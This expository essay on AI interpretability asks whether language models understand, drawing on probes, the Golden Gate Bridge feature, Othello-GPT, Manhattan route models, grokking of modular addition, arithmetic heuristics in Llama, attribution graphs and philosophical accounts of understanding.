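Researchers can look for a pattern inside a language model that stands for a particular bridge, or for the position in a board game, without first settling whether the model is conscious. But they do need to decide what would count as finding one. Before they say that a pattern represents a thing, they usually want it to pass three tests:

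1. The pattern is active when the thing comes up in many guises, such as its name, a description, a photograph or a sentence in another language.
2. The pattern is active for little else.
3. The model uses the pattern in producing its answers.

Each test rules out a different mistake. A pattern that is active only for the words "Golden Gate" may have more to do with those words than with the bridge. If it is just as active for the Eiffel Tower, it probably has to do with landmarks in general. And a pattern could be active for exactly the right things and still make no difference to what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz take a demanding version of the third test from recent philosophical work. It requires the pattern to help cause what the model says about the thing and to help explain why the model gets it right.

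### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers collect some texts that have a certain property and others that lack it. They run all the texts through the model and record its activity at one layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, then learns a list of weights w and a single number b, and computes

w · x + b

where x is the recorded activity. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in x by the matching weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the probe answers that the text has the property. The researchers then check its answers on new texts.

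The choice of texts affects what a probe learns to detect. If half the texts are about politicians and half are recipes, a probe that separates them may have learned to detect politics, or any mention of people.

Even a well-trained probe shows only that someone could extract the information from the model's activity. Someone who knows how much milk a shop had in the morning can work out from the till receipts how much is left, even though the till does not keep track of the milk or need that number to charge customers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, warns against confusing the claim that information is present with the claim that the model's behaviour depends on it. Probes mainly support the first claim, and interventions the second. So the probe that classified statements as true or false from the activity of Llama-3-8B does not show, by itself,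 that the model uses this information when it answers a question.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024 researchers at Anthropic published a much-discussed attempt to find features in a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap, so the researchers could not find the features by examining neurons one at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead trained a second network to rebuild the activity at Claude's middle layer as a sum:

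activity ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × pattern 1) + (strength of feature 2 × pattern 2) + …

Training penalised the second network for rebuilding the activity badly and for using many features at once. This pushed it towards a large dictionary of features, only a few of which it needed for any one token. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

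One of the 34 million features seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. It did well on the first test. Anthropic reports that it was active for discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Pictures of the bridge activated it too, although the researchers had built the dictionary from text alone.

For the second test, the team took about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the label "Golden Gate Bridge". They also checked a number of the examples themselves. The text was essentially always about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but sometimes about other bridges, monuments or tourist attractions when it was weakly active. The team chose this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical.

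*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside reader, objects that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strongest cases. One suggestion in the comments is to ignore any activity below about half of the maximum. This would make the label more accurate, but the rest of the network still receives the weak activity and may use it for something else. Beckmann and Queloz say the strength of such a feature is best read as how relevant the bridge is to predicting the next token. That would explain weak activity for a similar bridge, such as one in Lisbon, but not activity in texts unrelated to bridges or landmarks.

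The team tested the third requirement by turning the feature up. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally answers that it is an AI and has none. With the feature fixed at ten times its usual maximum, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and suspension cables. The company briefly let the public talk to this version, named *Golden Gate Claude*, which steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge.

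The details of this answer fit the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, so the feature must be connected to things the model has learned about that bridge and not just to the word "bridge". But ten times the maximum is far outside the range in which the model normally works, and the model is wrong to say it is a bridge, so the answer doesn't show that the feature helps the model get things right. A stricter test would be to turn the feature down and check whether the model could still answer ordinary questions about the bridge, such as which city it is in.

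The J-space experiments on Claude came closer to this stricter test. When researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named a different author but continued the passage in the same language. A pattern can therefore pass the third test for some of a model's answers and fail it for others.

### From concepts to facts

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. In their terms, a model has *conceptual understanding* when a single feature connects the many ways one thing can appear, as the bridge feature does. They also mention a feature for eyes, which Tarng and colleagues found in 2025, that was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in the text smiley ":)", and for code that draws an eye. It is hard to think of a spelling pattern that would explain why all these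 texts activate the same feature.

Human concepts are also connected to one another. People who have the concept of a cat normally know that cats are mammals, and a model's feature for cats can likewise activate one for mammals. Beckmann and Queloz treat this connection as part of conceptual understanding because being a mammal is part of what a cat is. But the Golden Gate Bridge just happens to be in San Francisco, and someone could have the concept of the bridge without knowing that. When a model has learned how the things it has features for are actually related, they say it has *state-of-the-world understanding*, which is roughly an understanding of facts.

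Beckmann and Queloz give a simplified account of how a network could store the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Training adjusts the weights in one part of a layer so that activating the pattern for the bridge also activates the pattern for San Francisco. Later parts of the network can then use the second pattern to answer a question about where the bridge is. Several groups have intervened on models and found that these parts of the layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts. The account is less certain for facts that change. The bridge opened in 1937, so a text set in 1900 should not place it in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year could block the usual connection, but they do not know of anyone who has tested this.

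Their third and highest tier is grasping a principle that unifies many facts, which raises the question of what procedures a model follows.

These findings show some of the structure that an internal-model account of understanding requires, but Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the bridge feature serves some of the functions of a human concept. They also acknowledge that researchers still dispute how reliable the dictionaries are, since a dictionary can split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents.

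### A board that the model never saw

Researchers used the board game Othello to test whether a model can keep track of something that changes constantly.

Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square. Black may have played on F5 three moves ago, but the disc there could be white by now.

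In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move using only lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. To check that it had not just memorised games, the team trained another version without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. This version still predicted legal moves in those games.

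The team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. Linear probes made many mistakes, but a more powerful kind of probe, a small neural network, got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe failed on a copy of the network with random weights. Its accuracy on the trained model must therefore have come mostly from what the model had learned, rather than from the probe working out the board for itself, even though the list of moves and the rules together determine where every disc is.

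Li compares the next step to an experiment on a crow. Suppose a crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves in a board game and begins to call out legal moves too. The friends find a grid of seeds on its perch that matches the position on their board. They move some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The friends can conclude that the crow was using the seeds to choose its calls.

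Li's team left the list of moves alone and changed Othello-GPT's internal activity until the probe read a different board, for example one with a white disc in place of a black one. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Such boards had never occurred in the model's training, so it could not have memorised what usually follows them.

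Because the linear probes failed, the model might not have represented the board at all, and the more powerful probes might have worked it out from the model's tangled activations. Beckmann and Queloz compare this worry to jet streams in a climate simulation. An expert can find jet streams in the numbers even if no part of the program represents one, and nobody would say that the program understands them.

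In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read every square with almost perfect accuracy if they were trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Earlier linear probes had been less accurate because they were trained to classify discs as black or white.

The change made such a difference because a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. Let s be +1 if a disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1, but no weighted sum of s and t always has the same sign as their product. So if the model stored the board as "mine" and "yours", a linear probe for black and white would fail even though the board was stored in a simple form. Storing it this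 way also makes sense, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

### How orderly the board is

Researchers still disagree about how orderly this internal board is. Beckmann and Queloz think it is surprisingly orderly. They point to the success of the linear probes and to their two-dimensional plot of the patterns for all 64 squares, where neighbouring squares on the board tended to be neighbours too, with recognisable rows and columns. They add that part of this layout may come from the method, since Li's team had found a weaker and more jumbled version of it with probes trained on random mixtures of the moves. Nobody has yet shown that the model uses the layout.

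Other findings suggest a more complicated account. Nanda's team noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because so few squares are left that a simpler method works. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found many narrow rules inside the network. One of them updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and make the model more likely to predict moves on the edge of the board late in the game, when such moves are more common.

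These findings are compatible. Othello-GPT may build its representation of the board from many narrow rules and then use that representation to predict moves. The narrow rules are a reason to expect mistakes in unusual positions, but they don't show that the model lacks a representation of the board.

Beckmann and Queloz count Othello-GPT as a case of state-of-the-world understanding that changes as the game goes on. They also think the model can consider facts about the board together. Li's team measured how much each square contributed to the model's top prediction. In a version trained on random legal games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered, while the predictions of a version trained on expert games also depended on distant squares, much as an expert's choice depends on the whole position.

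However, they call the model a "fruit fly", a simple organism that is convenient to study. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the list of moves determines the state of every square. The world that people talk about is open-ended, and text describes it incompletely and often wrongly. Yuan and Søgaard found in 2025 that several newer and larger language models develop similar internal representations of the board when they learn Othello, so the result does not depend on one small model, though it still concerns only Othello.

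Othello-GPT also bears on the argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn what the forms relate to. Like the octopus on the telegraph cable, it received only strings of symbols, yet it recovered the arrangement of the board that those strings were about. But the same structure would fit any game with the same rules, just as one set of equations fits both electric current and water in pipes. A critic can therefore accept the result and still say that the model has learned a structure without connecting it to anything.

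### Good directions from an impossible map

Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, tests for world models by working out what map a model's answers imply, rather than looking for a map inside the network. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, he describes a model that he and his colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate directions between two points 99% of the time. But when the team tried to draw a single street map that fit all of its directions, the map included roads that don't exist, jumps across Central Park, and diagonal streets cutting through the city's grid.

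This can happen because a model can get each turn of a route right without having a map that is consistent across routes. Suppose one taxi reaches a corner from the north and another from the west. The same streets lead away from the corner for both, but a model that has only a list of each taxi's past turns has to treat the two lists as ending in the same place. Vafa's model often did not. He describes getting one map of Manhattan when he turned right and "a completely different map" when he turned left.

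Even a model with a fairly good map could add many impossible streets by slipping occasionally. If it gives 10,000 routes and 1% of them are wrong, those 100 routes may each add one. But when Vafa's team forced the model to take detours, the number of routes it completed correctly fell sharply. A driver who has a good map but sometimes misreads it should cope with a closed street nearly as well as with an open one. The model's trouble with detours suggests that it had learned sequences of turns that usually work.

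In 2025 Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on physics. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict the next positions very accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had based its predictions on something like this law, it should have been easy to train it a little further to predict the forces. Its forces were poor, however, and the formula that fitted them best was not Newton's. It also changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

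The same team tested models trained on Othello and found that they tended to recover only as much of the board as they needed to tell which moves were legal. The models could treat two different positions much the same if both allowed the same next moves. This limits the earlier conclusion about Othello-GPT but doesn't overturn it. Li's interventions showed that the model uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves. Vafa's tests measure whether a model will readily use the same representation for a new purpose, and a model could fail them while still using it to predict moves.

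The network in the planet result may still have understood something about orbits. Johannes Kepler, who died before Newton was born, could predict where Mars would be from the shape of its orbit. The network lacked the deeper explanation, and it had no single formula that covered all the solar systems it had seen.

The results on routes and orbits come from fairly small networks that researchers trained for one task. Vafa also gives the example, in the Harvard Gazette, of asking a general language model how to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and grass so that the marble ends up on top. Models answer correctly, although presumably nobody had asked the question before. He accepts that this looks like a working model of everyday physics, but says such models often fail under closer examination. The Manhattan study doesn't show that current large models have an equally bad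 map of Manhattan, since they have trained on far more than lists of turns, including descriptions of the grid itself. It does show that a model can be 99% accurate and still have a very bad map, which is a reason to test larger models for consistency as well as accuracy.

### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn offers an account of understanding that can explain both why these systems succeed and why they fail. On his account, a system understands some property of a target to the extent that:

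- it contains an internal model that is good enough for some aspect of the target;
- this model tracks the property without just memorising cases;
- stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target;
- the system can use the model to derive predictions that are at least roughly right.

In Othello-GPT, for example, one link is the convention that a certain token stands for a move to square D6. Freeborn requires the system itself to make the predictions. If only a researcher's probe can get the answer out of a network, the network cannot derive it.

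He distinguishes tracking from memorising partly by how much a system compresses what it has learned. A rule H captures something real in the data D only if

length of H + length of D given H < length of D

where "D given H" is whatever one still has to write down once one has the rule. The formula for falling objects meets this condition easily, because it replaces a long table of times and distances with one line and some small corrections. A table that merely repeats the data saves nothing.

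Compression isn't enough, because a system can also compress an accidental pattern. So Freeborn adds that the system's predictions should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. The taxi model seems to do badly by this standard. The route a taxi took to a corner doesn't affect which streets lead away from it, but it did affect the model's predictions of those streets.

On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks that neural networks often have some. His ideal of scientific understanding is much more demanding. At its best, he says, science states its models in symbols that other people can inspect, derives what it explains from something more basic, and covers many cases with a few principles. Newton's laws do all of this for cannonballs and planets. Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" says that neural networks typically track real regularities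 but fall short of this ideal. They store what they learn in variables that do not match the natural ones, and they combine many solutions that each work only for a limited range of inputs. A small difference in the input can therefore move them from one solution to another and change their performance abruptly.

Freeborn illustrates the difference with his own experiment on the orbit of Mars, using the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. One network learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the recorded positions and captured some real patterns, such as the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but nothing in it corresponded to the shape of the orbit. In a second version, Freeborn built in the assumption that Mars moves round the Sun in an ellipse and left the system to learn the details. It estimated the eccentricity, a measure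 of how far the orbit departs from a circle, at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and the Martian year at 687.05 days, compared with a modern figure of about 687.

The second version looks much more like Kepler's achievement, but Freeborn admits that it relies heavily on Kepler's work, because someone had to supply the ellipse. He leaves open whether a more powerful network could manage without this help. His comparison shows that a network can predict something very well while storing it in a form that makes other questions about it hard to answer. Vafa's planetary network had the same problem when it was tested on forces instead of positions.

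Freeborn concedes more about people. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and her skill would probably fail on the Moon. He thinks much human understanding, perhaps most of it, is like this and still counts as understanding. This supports a modest version of the reply from partial grasp. If people understand how balls move without meeting the scientific ideal, a network's failure to meet that ideal does not show that it understands nothing. But the reply doesn't cover every failure. A cab driver may have a distorted picture of Manhattan and no theory of street grids, but turning left on the way to Central Park does not make her think she can drive straight across it.

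Freeborn chose geometry, arithmetic, orbits and Othello because it is clear what the network would have to track in each case. He does not extend his verdict to large language models. For them, he thinks researchers must first determine whether a model has an internal model of language, which captures such things as grammar and how the meanings of words combine, and then whether this also gives it an internal model of the world that the language describes. The bridge feature illustrates the difference. It connects photographs with descriptions in several languages, which is more than a pattern in English text could do. But to find out whether the model has a good internal map of San Francisco, researchers would have to check whether its directions to the bridge from every part of the city agree with one another.

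## Whether a model works by principles or by shortcuts

A model that has a feature for a bridge, or an internal picture of a game board, still has to use it to produce an answer. It may apply a general rule or rely on shortcuts that work only for familiar questions. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model reaches the top tier, *principled understanding*, when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact rule that connects them. EQUATION, the imaginary program that computes how far an object falls, has such a rule because a programmer wrote it in. Nobody writes rules into a neural network, so researchers have to find out whether training produces one, as it did in at least one small network.

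### Adding on a circle

Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Each hour on a clock face takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Adding the angles gives the right answer without subtracting 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned to add in this way. They trained it on addition that starts again at 113 instead of 12. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 8 comes after 7. By the end of training, it also got nearly all the sums outside the training set right.

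The network answers a sum a + b by giving every possible answer c a score and choosing the highest. With a single circle, the score would be

score(c) = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

A cosine is 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and lower otherwise. For 8 + 6 on the clock, the answer 2 scores cos(240° + 180° − 60°) = cos 360° = 1. The answer 3 scores cos 330° = 0.87, and the answer 8 scores cos 180° = −1. The network's first step gives it the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and it combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

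cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar formula gives the sine.

One circle is not enough for 113 numbers. Each step round it is only 3.2°, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy could make it win. On a faster circle, where each step covers 52/113 of a turn, the neighbouring answer scores −0.97. But fifty of these steps come to almost exactly 23 turns, so the answer fifty places away now scores 0.998. The network solves this problem by using five circles with different steps and adding up the scores:

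score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here 2π is a full turn, and k/113 is the fraction of a turn that one step covers. If the circles are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5. The answer next to it scores about −2, and the answer fifty places away scores about 0.1, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The network did worse when the team removed any of the five circles from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

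### How memorising gave way to the rule

After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them but still got most other sums wrong. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

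Nanda and colleagues found that the change behind this sudden jump was gradual. They deleted the five circles from the network's scores at different stages of training and checked how well it still did on the sums it had trained on. At first the deletion hardly mattered, because the network was using memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the deletion did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on the rule, although its accuracy on new sums had barely improved. It then shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which hampered the rule.

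The rule replaced the memorised table because of how the team trained the network. Besides correcting mistakes, the training kept shrinking all the weights a little, and the rule needs smaller weights than the table. Without this shrinking or something similar, the networks never switched to the rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how training turns random weights into circles in an even simpler network.

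This network doesn't merely repeat stored answers, since most of the sums were not in its training set. However, it understands very little. It can't subtract or do anything else with numbers except add them. The researchers also chose a task with an unusually tidy solution. Even on this task, different training settings can produce different circuits, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work.

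### A decimal calculator for months and weekdays

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so one might have expected Llama to go six steps round a circle of twelve.

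The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's activity from one question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers when copied into a sum, so at that point the model had calculated a total but had not yet converted it to a month.

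Llama uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Researchers traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of a single layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons work with repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which suit decimal numbers but not weeks or years. Two of them track whether the total is odd or even, and switching those two off made the model more likely to be off by one.

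The same few neurons also add hours and plain numbers, which is good evidence that the model hasn't simply memorised phrases about months. The model is worse at the next step, converting the total to a month. It got 82% of the months questions right when they asked about at most a year ahead, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. Other tests used questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of these tests, the copied activity produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example, so a wrong month often didn't mean that the model had failed to add.

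Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts totals to months or how it answers questions about earlier months. They also warn that other models may do it differently.

### A bag of rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that four language models, including a slightly older version of the same Llama, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The team traced how the older Llama works out 226 − 68. One neuron becomes active whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each makes certain answers slightly more likely, and together they make 158 the most likely. The team could match 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns like these.

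They tested this by predicting which rules should matter for a given sum and switching off the neurons for those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for rules that should not matter. They also found that when the model got a sum wrong, the neurons that applied gave the right answer less support in total, even though more of them applied on average than when it got a sum right. The model's errors therefore did not seem to come from running out of rules.

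The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because several crude rules can together form an exact method. For 18 + 4, one rule might establish that the total is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and a third that it lies between 18 and 27. Each rule leaves several possible answers, but only 22 satisfies all three. Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 combine in a similar way. Even the method children learn at school depends on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15.

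So finding a rule of thumb inside a model does not show that the model lacks a principle. Researchers also need to know whether the rules work together in every case. The five circles work together for all 12,769 sums. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found don't always work together, because some fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern and the others don't always compensate. The team regards the circles as only part of a more complicated mechanism, which also has to subtract, multiply and divide. They admit that they sorted the neurons into patterns that people easily recognise, which may not be the patterns the model uses.

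### A diagnosis that the model did not state

Much of what people want from AI lacks the exact rules of arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. She had high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They had the model name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt had not named.

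Claude might have answered "visual disturbances" only because medical texts often mention them alongside the symptoms in the prompt, or it might have identified the disease first. To find out, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which as Claude answered. The patient's details activated features for preeclampsia, along with others for disorders of the bile ducts. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's first choice changed to decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

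The experiment shows that Claude's question depended on an unstated diagnosis, but it does not show principled understanding. Claude had connected a disease with its symptoms, which a student could do after memorising a table, whereas a good doctor also knows why preeclampsia affects a patient's sight. The result also comes from a single prompt.

A model can also use a shortcut and a better method at the same time. When Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph showed both a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento", so in this case the two-step path could decide the answer despite the shortcut.

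### Several circuits for one task

Attribution graphs leave parts of Claude unexplained because they are built from the readable imitation of it. Lindsey and colleagues put whatever the imitation misses into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy from Claude which earlier words it draws on at each point, without explaining why it draws on those words. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it with interventions.

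More than one explanation may pass such tests. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched the model's roughly 32,500 internal connections for a small set, or circuit, that could still pick the right name with all the others cut. Then they searched again, with a penalty for using the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both picked the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either, which is about what one would expect by chance.

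Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit found across twenty searches. On their own, these 11 were enough to get more than 90% of the sentences right, and just three of them were enough for 86.7%. The full model still did almost perfectly when the researchers removed any one of the three, but its accuracy fell to about 31% when they removed any two, so the three do seem to matter. However, when the researchers searched separately on sentences with each of the two possible orders of the names, they found good circuits that used none of the three.

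The phrase "the circuit for this task" is therefore misleading, but the result doesn't show which circuits GPT-2 normally uses. Suppose someone closes all but a few of the roads a woman could drive to work, finds that she still arrives, and then does the same with a different set of roads left open. He has learned that she can take either route, but not that she ever does. The researchers believe that the circuits they found are active in normal use, but their own theory gives a reason for caution. According to that theory, a large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets are bound to give nearly the same result.

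Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence fits only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues examined it formally for simple networks in 2025. Chen and colleagues found that common search methods can give different circuits for reasons that should be irrelevant. With one method, replacing John and Mary with other names was enough to change the circuit. They still think such circuits are real and affect what the model does. The explanation of modular addition is better supported, because each of the five circles was necessary and the rest of the output was not.

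### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think people run into trouble because they expect to find understanding in one place in the network. In their view, a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms working at once, some good and some bad. They call this polyphony, after the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on a table, add their own, and leave. On the last day, the jury has to give one verdict.

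Their account of understanding depends on what they call *sound circuitry*. This is a set of internal parts that match, closely enough and not by accident, the things and connections in a subject that matter for a task. It must also use this match, so that it would usually give correct answers if nothing interfered. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if:

1. it contains sound circuitry for the task;
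2. the case activates that circuitry;
3. the circuitry applies correctly to the case;
4. the circuitry controls the answer.

The circuitry may consist of several crude rules, as in addition, and may differ from case to case. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the model's sound circuitry is, and hold is how reliably that circuitry determines the answer.

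The model that gave directions in Manhattan may have learned a good map without using it reliably. Its impossible streets and its trouble with detours suggested that it had no such map. But Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague, in work not yet published, recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity. They say that on detours and unusually long trips, the model represented its own position on this map too weakly, and a wrong junction sometimes took its place.

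In other cases, a reliable mechanism is active but other mechanisms outweigh it. One group found a circuit that correctly computes whether a conclusion follows from its premises, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether the statements sound plausible. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. Another group studied mistakes in balancing brackets and raised accuracy from nearly zero to almost 100% by strengthening the reliable mechanisms.

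### Judging machines by human patterns

People often take one ability as evidence of another. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can normally write a verse that follows it. In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues reported that GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it said that the two words do not rhyme. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

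Millière and Rathkopf use the term *anthropocentric bias* for judging AI systems by assumptions that hold for people. They point out, for example, that a model may have an ability but fail to show it because it has to answer at once, with too little room for the computation. Queloz and Beckmann think Mancoridis and colleagues make a similar mistake. If a person explained a rule and then broke it, we would suspect that she had only memorised the explanation. In a language model, separate mechanisms may handle explaining, writing and checking, so a failure in one is weak evidence about the others.

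The same bias can make a model look better than it is. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in one kind of review or the other, and swapping a name often changed its classification. Someone who knew only the scores might assume, as they would of a person, that the model had understood what the reviewers said.

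The polyphonic account could make it too easy to excuse failures, because a defender can explain any mistake by saying that the model has the right circuitry but something else overrode it. This is a good explanation for the brackets, because researchers found the better mechanisms and showed what happened when they strengthened them. Nobody has done this for the rhymes, and Queloz and Beckmann admit that the model's behaviour alone cannot show whether the right circuitry was there. Until somebody finds it, the simpler explanation is that GPT-4o could not reliably do what it had explained.

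A defender might add that people are polyphonic too. Queloz and Beckmann agree that human minds consist of many mechanisms, but think people coordinate them better, often with the help of pen and paper or other people. Extra working space seems to help models as well. In a 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues, a model trained to reason in writing used moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. The version without this training could already make these moves, and most of the difference between the two versions disappeared when the researchers helped the one without the training choose its next move.

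### Whether anyone can do without the concept

Queloz and Beckmann offer what they call the *reintroduction argument* against those who think we should stop asking whether AI understands and describe only what the networks compute. They imagine a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. She tries to do this without the concept of understanding.

A description of the model's arithmetic does not help a doctor decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because the description is equally true of good and bad diagnoses. A score of 95% on a medical test helps a little, but the model could have reached it using shortcuts that may fail on her patient's unusual case. She could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on which disease the patient has, which she does not yet know.

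So she needs to know how the model reached its answer. She might ask whether its diagnosis depends on the facts that make a difference to the disease, whether it would survive a harmless change of wording, whether it agrees with what the model says about treatment, and whether it comes from a general rule. Philosophers have used each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she is still using the concept of understanding, even if she avoids the word.

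The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the matter is settled because a language model only matches patterns, since the doctor still has to distinguish patterns that follow the disease from patterns that follow the phrasing. It also shows why the question matters in practice, but not that everyone who asks such questions is asking about understanding. A fire inspector asks much the same questions as the doctor without asking whether a smoke alarm understands fire. The inspector checks whether the alarm reacts to smoke and not to steam, whether it is switched on, and whether its signal reaches the bell.

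### Reliability or understanding

This account measures more than how reliable a model is, if "reliable" means that the model usually gives the right answer. LOOK-UP is perfectly reliable for the times in its table, but nothing in it corresponds to how distance depends on time. The Manhattan model may contain a good map and still be unreliable on detours. Sound circuitry explains why a system is reliable when it is, and it gives people some reason to expect the right answer in untested cases.

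The critic can make the point better with a pocket calculator. Its internal states correspond to numbers, and its procedure works for any sum that fits on the display. Pressing the keys activates that procedure, and no other procedure competes with it to produce the answer. By the four conditions, the calculator seems to understand addition better than Llama does, yet most people would say it doesn't understand addition at all. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that it has a very narrow understanding, or say they meant their definition only for systems like language models. The first reply is hard to believe, and the second needs a reason for treating the calculator differently.

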